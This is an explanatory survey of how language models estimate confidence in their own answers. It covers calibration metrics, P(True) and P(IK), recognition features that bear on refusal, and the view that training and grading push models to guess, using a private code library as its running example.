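# Calibration, hallucination and self-verification of language models in unfamiliar domains

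## What it means for a model to judge its own answers

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes over its vocabulary. People who use such models to answer questions, write programs or operate other software often want to know how likely an answer is to be right. The model's token probabilities carry some information about this. The model can also write out a percentage, or review a finished answer and accept or reject it. Research on calibration and self-verification measures how well these indications predict whether an answer is right. Judging an answer is hardest when the task is far from the model's training data.

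Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant about pandas, a public Python library for working with tables. The training data contain plenty of pandas code, and the assistant's answers are fluent and mostly correct. The programmer then asks about a library that their company wrote but never published. These answers sound just as fluent and assured, but some of the functions in them do not exist.

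Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, built an artificial version of this case. They took 101 programming problems for pandas and renamed the library's keywords, but kept the underlying tasks the same. Pandas became "monkey", a dataframe became a "knowledgeframe" and `isin` became `iscontain`. Codex, a 12-billion-parameter code model from OpenAI, solved 18.88% of the original problems on a single attempt and 1.47% of the renamed ones.

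Giving a model the documentation for an unfamiliar library helps less than one might expect. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two real libraries so recent that the models had probably never seen them. On one, DeepSeek-V3 solved 29.95% of the tasks unaided and 39.04% with the full specification of every function it needed. With the other library's entire documentation in its prompt, the same model wrote 200 practice problems with solutions. Of these, 46% contained obvious runtime errors, often because the code called nonexistent functions or misused real ones. DeepSeek-V3 is old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest models may well do better.

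An invented function is a hallucination: a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve the word for confident errors and treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis that the reader can check. Under either definition, the programmer's problem is that the invented calls look just like the real ones. The assistant could instead abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. To abstain at the right times, it needs a number that tends to be lower for wrong answers.

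### Where a confidence number comes from

A confidence signal is any number that people treat as a measure of a model's certainty in an answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally as a score $s(x,a)$ between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that answer $a$ is correct for question $x$. Four kinds are in common use.

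The cheapest is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. If the answer has $T$ tokens, and $q_t$ is the probability that the model gave to token number $t$ in view of the question and the tokens before it, this is the product

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T.$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, whatever its quality, so researchers usually take the geometric mean, $(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T)^{1/T}$. If a function name has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.32 and the geometric mean is 0.69. For code, it may be better to use only the lowest token probability, here 0.4. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) reports that, across several code models, this minimum tends to be higher when the call is correct. An assistant can sound equally confident throughout an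 answer even when its token probabilities vary widely.

Most users never see token probabilities, but they can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes giving the model the question and its own full response, and asking it to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the response is correct. The rating divided by 100 is the stated confidence.

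Agreement among samples measures confidence without asking the model to rate its answers. The experimenter asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the most common answer appears. If seven out of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7. With ten samples, the confidence can change only in steps of 0.1. If the answers are free text, someone must first decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. A measure called semantic entropy builds on that grouping.

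The remaining signal comes from self-verification, a model's judgement of whether its own answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models from the AI company Anthropic a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They did not wait for the model to write its verdict. They read off the probability that it placed on the "True" option, and named this number P(True). Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes a close variant,

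$$c = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}}),$$

where $\ell_{\text{True}}$ and $\ell_{\text{False}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two words, pooled over spellings such as "true" and "TRUE", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone and before any answer exists.

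These signals need not agree, and even a single one can vary greatly depending on how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. Averaged over five open models and four question sets, the score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A report that a model "was 80% confident" therefore means little unless it specifies which signal was measured and under what prompt.

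### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that get 80% confidence, about 80% are right. If $S$ is the confidence score and $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Calibration is a property of a batch of answers. As Hu and colleagues point out, a calibrated model will be wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, and the definition of calibration doesn't specify which ones.

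The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups ("bins") $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each, and weights the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A model's expected calibration error (ECE) depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A more serious weakness is that a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

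The Brier score works answer by answer. With confidence $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) it is the mean squared difference,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the absolute numbers. Its measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plotting method, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives a plainer account. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; the AUROC is how often you win. Ties count as half a win:

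$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-),$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the confidences of the right and the wrong answer. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the AUROC where it was.

Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers about each of the two libraries, all at 90% confidence. It gets 88 right for the public library and 45 for the private one.

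| 100 answers about | Right | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public library | 88 | 90% on all | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.5 |
| Private library | 45 | 90% on all | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.5 |
| Private library, after lowering | 45 | 45% on all | 0 | 0.248 | 0.5 |
| Private library, with two levels | 45 | 80% on 50, 10% on 50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.85 |

On the private library, each right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the score is $0.45 \times 0.01 + 0.55 \times 0.81 = 0.45$. Lowering every confidence to 45% repairs the calibration completely and reduces the Brier score to 0.248. The programmer now knows that the batch as a whole is poor, which might send them to the documentation. But they still have 100 answers with the same number on each, 55 of them wrong, and no idea which to check first.

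In the last row the model puts 80% on fifty answers, of which 40 are right, and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 are right. Accuracy is the same as before and so is the ECE, but the programmer can use the first fifty with moderate care and throw the rest away. The Brier score registers the difference because it splits into parts, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence, the split is

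$$\text{BS} = \sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 \;-\; \sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{acc}_m - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is overall accuracy. The first sum is miscalibration. The second, the resolution, measures how far the groups differ from one another in accuracy, and the last term depends only on how many answers are right. Going from one level of confidence to two adds 0.1225 of resolution, and that is the whole of the improvement from 0.248 to 0.125.

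AUROC is also limited, because it ignores how high the reported confidence is. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares two predictors that are both right 65% of the time, one always reporting 65% confidence and the other 99%. Their AUROCs are identical, but a system that acts on anything above 95% would act on every answer from the second and none from the first. Pooling domains can mislead too. If all 200 of the assistant's answers are pooled, with 90% confidence on the public library and the corrected 45% on the private one, the AUROC is 0.74. That looks respectable, but it reflects only the difference between the libraries. Within each library, the ranking is still no better than chance.

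The same separation appears in trained models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several paragraphs, rewarding it only for correct answers. It got 63% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, an ECE of 0.37 and a Brier score of 0.37, the same figures it would get by stating 100% every time. The researchers then tried other signals on the same answers. A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations brought the ECE down to 0.10 but reached an AUROC of only 0.55. The average probability of the answer tokens ranked the answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was still 0.36. The choice between these signals depends on whether one needs calibrated percentages or a good order for checking answers.

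Near-constant confidence also occurs outside small research models. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found that several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, had mean confidence of 0.99 to 1.00 but accuracies between 56% and 72%. In the same evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.838 confidence at 83.8% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.027. Newer models have replaced all three, but little calibration data has been published for them. Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in the technical reports of major releases after GPT-4. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that commercial models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

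How well a model can abstain depends on its discrimination. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant also withholding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model still lost about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or higher.

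The self-check ranges from a strong signal to a worthless one, depending on the questions. In Phalod's tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's self-check scored 0.886 at ranking its answers to hard reasoning questions, against 0.555 for length-normalised token probability. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the scores were 0.667 and 0.593. The self-check of a smaller model, TinyLlama, scored 0.363 on the misconception questions, which is worse than chance, meaning it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones.

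### Bespoke and misaligned domains

A company's private library is a bespoke domain, a setting whose facts, rules or formats are local and scarcely present in training data. The model has never met the function names, and its training gives it little to go on either way. In a misaligned domain, habits learned in training point to the wrong answer. ("Misaligned" here describes a mismatch between task and training, and has nothing to do with a model having bad goals.)

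Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give a legal example. A distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in its Exhibit A, and another clause obliges the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model is asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. If it is given only the reporting clause, it uses the everyday meaning of the word and answers incorrectly. Nothing in that clause indicates that a definition is missing. The same model answers correctly when it is also given the definition.

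*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Python programs that begin by swapping two built-in functions, such as `len`, which measures length, and `print`, which displays text. Correct code after that line must use each name for the other's job. Every model scored by likelihood assigned a higher likelihood to code that ignored the swap than to correct code, and in some model families the gap was wider for larger models.

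The best models have since become good at following a redefinition they are shown. GPT-6-astra scored 99.8% on 1,244 such items in Wu and Xiao's tests. Their main experiment therefore withholds the definitions and compares the two kinds of domain, using made-up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Having the wrong meaning for a word led to more errors than having none. DeepSeek V4 Flash erred on 14.8% of questions about words in their usual meaning, 25.3% about invented words and 44.2% about familiar words with a new local meaning. For GPT-6-astra, the rates were 4.2%, 12.7% and 36.5%.

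The confidence signals were also weakest on the redefined words. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the AUROC for ranking errors on these words was 0.56 using agreement among samples and 0.46 using stated confidence, compared with 0.60 to 0.72 for the signals on the other two classes of word. The exact rates are somewhat noisy because a model drafted the answer keys, and when two other models checked a sample of 20 synthetic questions, both supported the key on 18. The gap between the classes is much too wide to be explained by this noise.

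Real settings are often both bespoke and misaligned. The renamed pandas library is bespoke because `iscontain` was not in any model's training data, and misaligned because years of public code bias models towards `isin`.

### Four views of self-judgement

Researchers disagree about how far a model's judgement of its own answers can be trusted in unfamiliar domains, and four views recur. The optimistic view is that these judgements are largely reliable. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models give well-calibrated probabilities on varied multiple-choice questions when the questions are suitably formatted, and that larger models are better at evaluating their own answers. On this view, poor calibration is due in large part to how the questions are asked.

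Another view is that training and grading are to blame. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense set out the argument that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score, and training towards such scores rewards confident guessing. If so, the solution would be to change what the scores reward.

A third school holds that checking is easier than answering. If so, a model can discard the attempts it rejects and even train on the rest, which would let it improve in a new domain with little help. Others hold that the same gaps in a model's knowledge affect both its answers and its checks. On this view, a model that has never seen Exhibit A will misread the clause both when it answers and when it checks. Correcting the error requires outside evidence, meaning information the model did not generate, such as a test result or the missing page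 of the contract.

For the programmer with the private library, the dispute depends on three questions that experiments can answer. The first is whether a model whose confidence is reliable on pandas is also reliable on the company's code. The second is whether training a model on the solutions it judged correct makes it invent fewer functions or makes it more confident in the ones it invents. The third is whether anyone can find any wrong self-judgements without already having the answers.

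## The view that models know what they know

The optimistic view is that a language model's computation contains a usable estimate of whether the model can answer a question. Defenders of this view can accept that chat assistants often sound sure of things they get wrong, but they argue that the right question, or a modest amount of training, will draw out the estimate. If they are right, an assistant's internal computation differs at least slightly between when it invents functions for a private library and when it recalls real ones from pandas.

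### Asking a model about its own answers

Early support came from Kadavath and colleagues, who in 2022 tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. They were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when each option was labelled with a letter, and calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included five solved examples.

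Calibration got worse when the models had to write out the whole answer, because the probability is then split among several wordings of the same answer ("Washington", "George Washington"). It also got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and giving it twenty solved examples did not fix this. This result weakens the optimistic view, because a model can do well on ordinary multiple choice by comparing the options with one another, while "none of the above" requires judging whether any of them is true.

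P(True) is the probability a model gives, when asked directly, that its own answer is correct. The researchers tested it on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, Python functions and missing words in stories. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty solved examples corrected most of the miscalibration but improved the AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

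The twenty examples came from the same test set as the questions and were already marked right or wrong. For a private library, someone would have to write such examples. Answers from smaller models were also easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model judged them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may fall close to the boundary between what it would accept and what it would reject.

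### Predicting success from the question alone

P(IK) drops the proposed answer altogether. To train it, the researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and graded the attempts against the key. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then gave the model a small extra output, which produces one number after the last token of the question, and trained the whole model to predict the labels. For a question with $k$ right answers out of $n$, the training loss at a predicted probability $p$ is

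$$L(p) = -k \log p - (n-k)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = k/n$. For 20 out of 30 the best prediction is therefore 0.67, the model's own success rate on that question.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. To test P(IK) on unfamiliar tasks, Kadavath and colleagues compared a version trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four tasks in the table below. Neither version was trained on the word problems.

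| Test task | AUROC, trivia training | Brier score, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier score, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

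On every other task, models trained on trivia kept some ability to tell questions they could answer from those they couldn't, and larger models did this better, but the probabilities they gave were much less reliable. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. On the story passages, its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, because it gave nearly every question a low probability.

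Most of these errors were toward underconfidence, which would make an assistant withhold good answers. That is a nuisance but safer than inventing functions. On the word problems, however, the version with broader training was overconfident.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document, although its training contained only bare questions. On the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%, and it rose to 78% with a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt. Partial solutions to mathematics problems also raised P(IK). Correct ones raised it more, but incorrect ones still raised it to some extent. The effect of documents is probably the most encouraging result for private domains, where the facts a model lacks are often written down somewhere.

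A score like this could simply measure how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only model B got right. The corresponding averages for model B were 0.477 and 0.409. So a small part of the score reflects what the particular model has learned.

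### What later training changed

These results are four years old and describe a kind of model that few people now use. Developers now almost always finish training with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. Kadavath and colleagues found that an early assistant trained this way, using human feedback, looked badly overconfident. They corrected most of the overconfidence on three test sets by dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities.

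A more recent version of P(True), from Xie, Liu and Yao's *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), needs no solved examples. It is a yes-or-no check with essentially the same formula as Phalod's. On trivia, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an AUROC of 0.829 with this check, but its ECE was 0.255. The researchers report that confidence drops towards zero on hard material and jumps to nearly one once accuracy passes some threshold.

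The earlier finding that larger models are better calibrated still holds, but in a weaker form. Across seven tasks, some scored by the self-check and some by the probability of the chosen label, average ECE fell from 0.163 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.116 in the 30-billion-parameter version. AUROC barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.810. The error rate also fell, from 22% to 15%, so much of the improvement in ECE may come from the larger model being right more often while staying almost certain of its answers.

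Xie and colleagues could also reverse the damage by training the smaller Qwen3 model further on correct answers, many of which it had generated itself. This raised the average AUROC to 0.879 and cut the ECE to 0.034. They then let the model look up documents only when its confidence was low. On trivia, it achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from looking everything up, with 58% of the lookups. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the improvement is weak evidence about new domains. But it does suggest that reinforcement learning had distorted the signal without destroying it. The rival view, which attributes the problem to training and grading, starts from the same distortion.

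### Known and unknown names inside the model

The evidence so far concerns only the number a model outputs. Other researchers have looked inside the model for the source of that number. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, or features, correspond to something a person can recognise.

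They asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between. For each feature $j$ they then computed

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f_j$ is the share of names in that group on which the feature was active. To find features that work for names in general, they looked for the highest score on the worst of the four types. One feature was active on LeBron James and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine". Another, found with the difference reversed, was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, on "Turquoise Submarine" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

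A feature that correlates with ignorance might still have no influence on what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the model's internal state $x$ while it runs:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d.$$

Adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

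The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet had any chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have attached refusal to a recognition signal that was already there, as one would expect on the optimistic view. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the signal may be specific to recalling facts about named things and need not imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

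In 2025, researchers used circuit tracing on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model refuses to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active on almost any question in chat format, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the model recognises a name, other features suppress this group and the model answers. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no record of such a person, but it answered basketball when asked about Michael Jordan. When the researchers artificially activated the recognition features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport apparently at random.

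The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model has no specific title to recall. But because the name is familiar, some of the recognition features become active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppress the "can't answer" features. Instead of refusing, the model gives a plausible title, that of a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When the researchers suppressed the recognition features strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

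The mechanism checks the name rather than the fact the question was about. The interventions had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity, so these features are probably only part of the explanation.

If this account also holds in bespoke domains, a function called `iscontain` should look unfamiliar to a model and leave its refusal in place. A company function called `merge` that works differently from the one in pandas should look familiar and switch the refusal off. Models should therefore abstain least where a local rule gives a common word a new meaning, as the distribution agreement did with "Trademarks". Wu and Xiao's finding that models made more errors on redefined words than on invented ones fits this prediction, but they measured answers rather than internal features, and the errors could have other causes.

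In the closest test, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) asked four Polish models about people and places, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories. Before a model produced any answer, a simple measure of the concentration of its internal activity separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The measure separated famous from obscure real names equally well, so the models were not just detecting odd spelling.

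Among famous athletes, however, the same measure separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the model's uncertainty about its first word. Recognition was nearly perfect even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but under a strict judge that model described none of the 42 famous athletes fully correctly. The largest, with 11 billion, got 19 fully right. A confident false claim about a famous athlete is the same kind of failure as the Karpathy paper. Brzezinka predicted correctness better using semantic entropy over five sampled answers, which reached an AUROC of up to 0.87.

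Current commercial models also sometimes treat unfamiliar names as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5.1% of made-up names, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.9%. When a name was almost identical to a public figure's, they took it for the real person in 66.0% and 95.3% of cases respectively. This is often what the user wants when they misspell a celebrity's name, but it would be a mistake in a codebase where `isin` and `iscontain` are different things.

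### Teaching models to express the signal

A good internal signal doesn't help the programmer if the model never acts on it. Brzezinka's Polish models recognised names almost perfectly, yet in 2,520 answers about athletes they refused only twice and hedged once. Models differ widely in how often they admit ignorance. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people of varying fame and found that one group often said they didn't know a name, while another always supplied a confident biography.

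Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argue that prompting alone cannot close this gap. They turned a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects into open questions and tested several open models. Asking for a percentage or a true-or-false verdict gave poor calibration, and stronger models did no better. The researchers then graded the models' answers and trained each model to predict the grades.

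The simplest method trained a small classifier, or probe, on the internal activity of the unchanged model. It beat prompting on multiple-choice questions but not on open questions. Training small add-on weights inside the model as well, and phrasing the task as a question about correctness, worked better on the open questions. Training on about 1,000 graded answers gave most of the benefit of training on 20,000. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions cut the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%.

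The trained estimates remained reliable on subjects that were nearly absent from the training data, and they were lower for unanswerable questions. In a study with 181 participants, people who saw trained confidence scores relied on the model more when the score was high, while those who saw random scores mostly ignored them.

Kapoor and colleagues then tested what the models had learned. In one version they kept the grades but replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong one, so that only the question could predict the grade. This version performed much worse than full training but about as well as the probe. Some of the signal therefore reflects which topics the models tend to get wrong. They also found that Mistral 7B, trained this way, predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own.

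This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "models know what they know". If another model can do the job as well or better, most of the signal is about the question and the answer, and little of it is information that only the model has about itself. Kadavath and colleagues' experiment with two models also supports this reading, although they found that a small part of the signal was model-specific. A second model can help with public facts, but it would presumably have no more information about a private library than the first.

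Later work trains models to reflect what they know in their ordinary answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples several answers to each training question to estimate how well the model knows it, scales the training signal accordingly, and encourages "I don't know" on questions the model doesn't know. The trained model admits ignorance more often while keeping its accuracy on questions it can answer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares ways of matching training answers to a model's knowledge. One variant, Recall Rewrite, was much better at refusing questions about invented concepts and false premises. It also refused most often overall, so some of this success may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

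### Whether the signal reaches unfamiliar material

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that it helps the programmer. Trivia, famous athletes and exam subjects are public material, and a signal that researchers can detect on those subjects may be absent in a domain the model was barely trained on. Hu and colleagues note that models hallucinate more about rare medical conditions with sparse training data, which is where a warning would be most useful.

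Some of a probe's ability to predict errors may come from dates, topics or keywords in the question rather than from the model's state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared probes with classifiers given only the question. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted whether a failed question would end in a refusal or an invented answer 7.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers. Its advantage in predicting whether an answer would be correct was about 3 points at most, which was within the noise. The model refused 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended, and never refused one about an older fact it had failed to learn.

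The gain from using internal activity sometimes persists with better baselines. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added internal activity to a predictor that already used the models' outputs. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base, it rose by at most 0.004, but the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.

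Brzezinka's second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), also supports the critics. It tested whether the recognition signal rises with a name's popularity on the Polish Wikipedia. In models with extensive Polish training, the rank correlation (1 would be a perfect match in order) was 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 it was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text raised it from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. Every model family distinguished real names from invented ones, but finer distinctions of familiarity seem to come with exposure, and models have had no exposure to a private codebase.

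Defenders reply that critics confuse having a familiarity signal with acting on it. Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B, the only model in that study that refused on its own, along its familiarity direction. Steering one way raised refusals on famous names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way cut refusals on unfamiliar names from 73% to zero. On this reading, a model that never refuses may have a good signal and lack only the training to use it.

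Results from Llama 3.2 3B offer some support for this view. Kazei found that a probe on the model was 21 to 25 points better than the question-only classifiers at predicting correct answers to trivia. The probe also kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when it was moved to a different question set, while probes on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it was answering confidently and wrongly, and the reports on the other two models describe no similar training. This training may explain the difference, but one model is weak evidence, and all the question sets tested general knowledge.

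Defenders can also argue that a weak recognition signal is correct in an unfamiliar domain. If a model registers `iscontain` as unfamiliar, it has all the information it needs to stop and ask for the documentation. This argument works for new vocabulary but not for `merge` or "Trademarks", where recognition is strong and points to the wrong meaning. The optimistic view then depends on a signal tied to the particular fact, which was much harder to read than familiarity with a name in the experiments on famous athletes.

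## The view that training and grading teach models to guess

A model may write a confident call to `iscontain` even if it registers the name as unfamiliar. Some researchers attribute this to the incentives in training and testing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to some false statements even if that text contains no false statements. Later training could remove many of these errors, but developers tune their models to do well on tests where a guess scores better than "I don't know".

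Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Why a good predictor of text makes things up

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it predicts text very poorly, and pretraining selects for good prediction. To show that good prediction leads to errors, Kalai and colleagues compare generating valid statements with recognising them, which is in a sense easier.

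Let $V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $E$ the set of plausible falsehoods. The training text is a sample from a larger body of language, which for simplicity contains no falsehoods. Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of statement $x$ in that larger body, and $\hat{p}(x)$ the probability that the trained model generates $x$. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that it generates a statement in $E$.

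Now imagine a recognition test. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the language, and half are falsehoods picked at random from $E$. The model can serve as a classifier for this test: it accepts a statement if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of items it gets wrong, then

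$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their total frequency in the language.

The proof bounds accepted and rejected falsehoods separately. If the classifier accepts a share $a$ of the falsehoods, the model generates accepted falsehoods at a rate of at least $a$, because each has a probability above $1/|E|$. If the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up a share $b$ of the language, the model must put a probability of at least $b - \delta$ on rejected statements. Valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, since each rejected one has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less, and the rest is falsehood. The model's error rate is therefore at least $a + b - |V|/|E| - \delta$, where $a + b$ is twice the classifier's error rate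 because valid statements and falsehoods each make up half the test.

For birthdays that the training text never mentions, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one and no pattern to learn. The classifier can do no better than chance, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1$ and the bound is $1 - 1/364 - \delta$, which means that any date the model names is almost certainly wrong.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the accepted statements had too much total probability, scaling them all down would lower the training loss, and a well-trained model has little left to gain from such scaling. Kalai and colleagues treat a small $\delta$ as a weak form of calibration. This kind of calibration compares the model's probabilities with how often statements occur in text, rather than its confidence with its accuracy. An assistant can lose it and still have confidence that matches its accuracy.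 For example, an assistant could answer from a fixed database and decline everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text poorly. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable, and the result applies only to models that still imitate the language they learned from.

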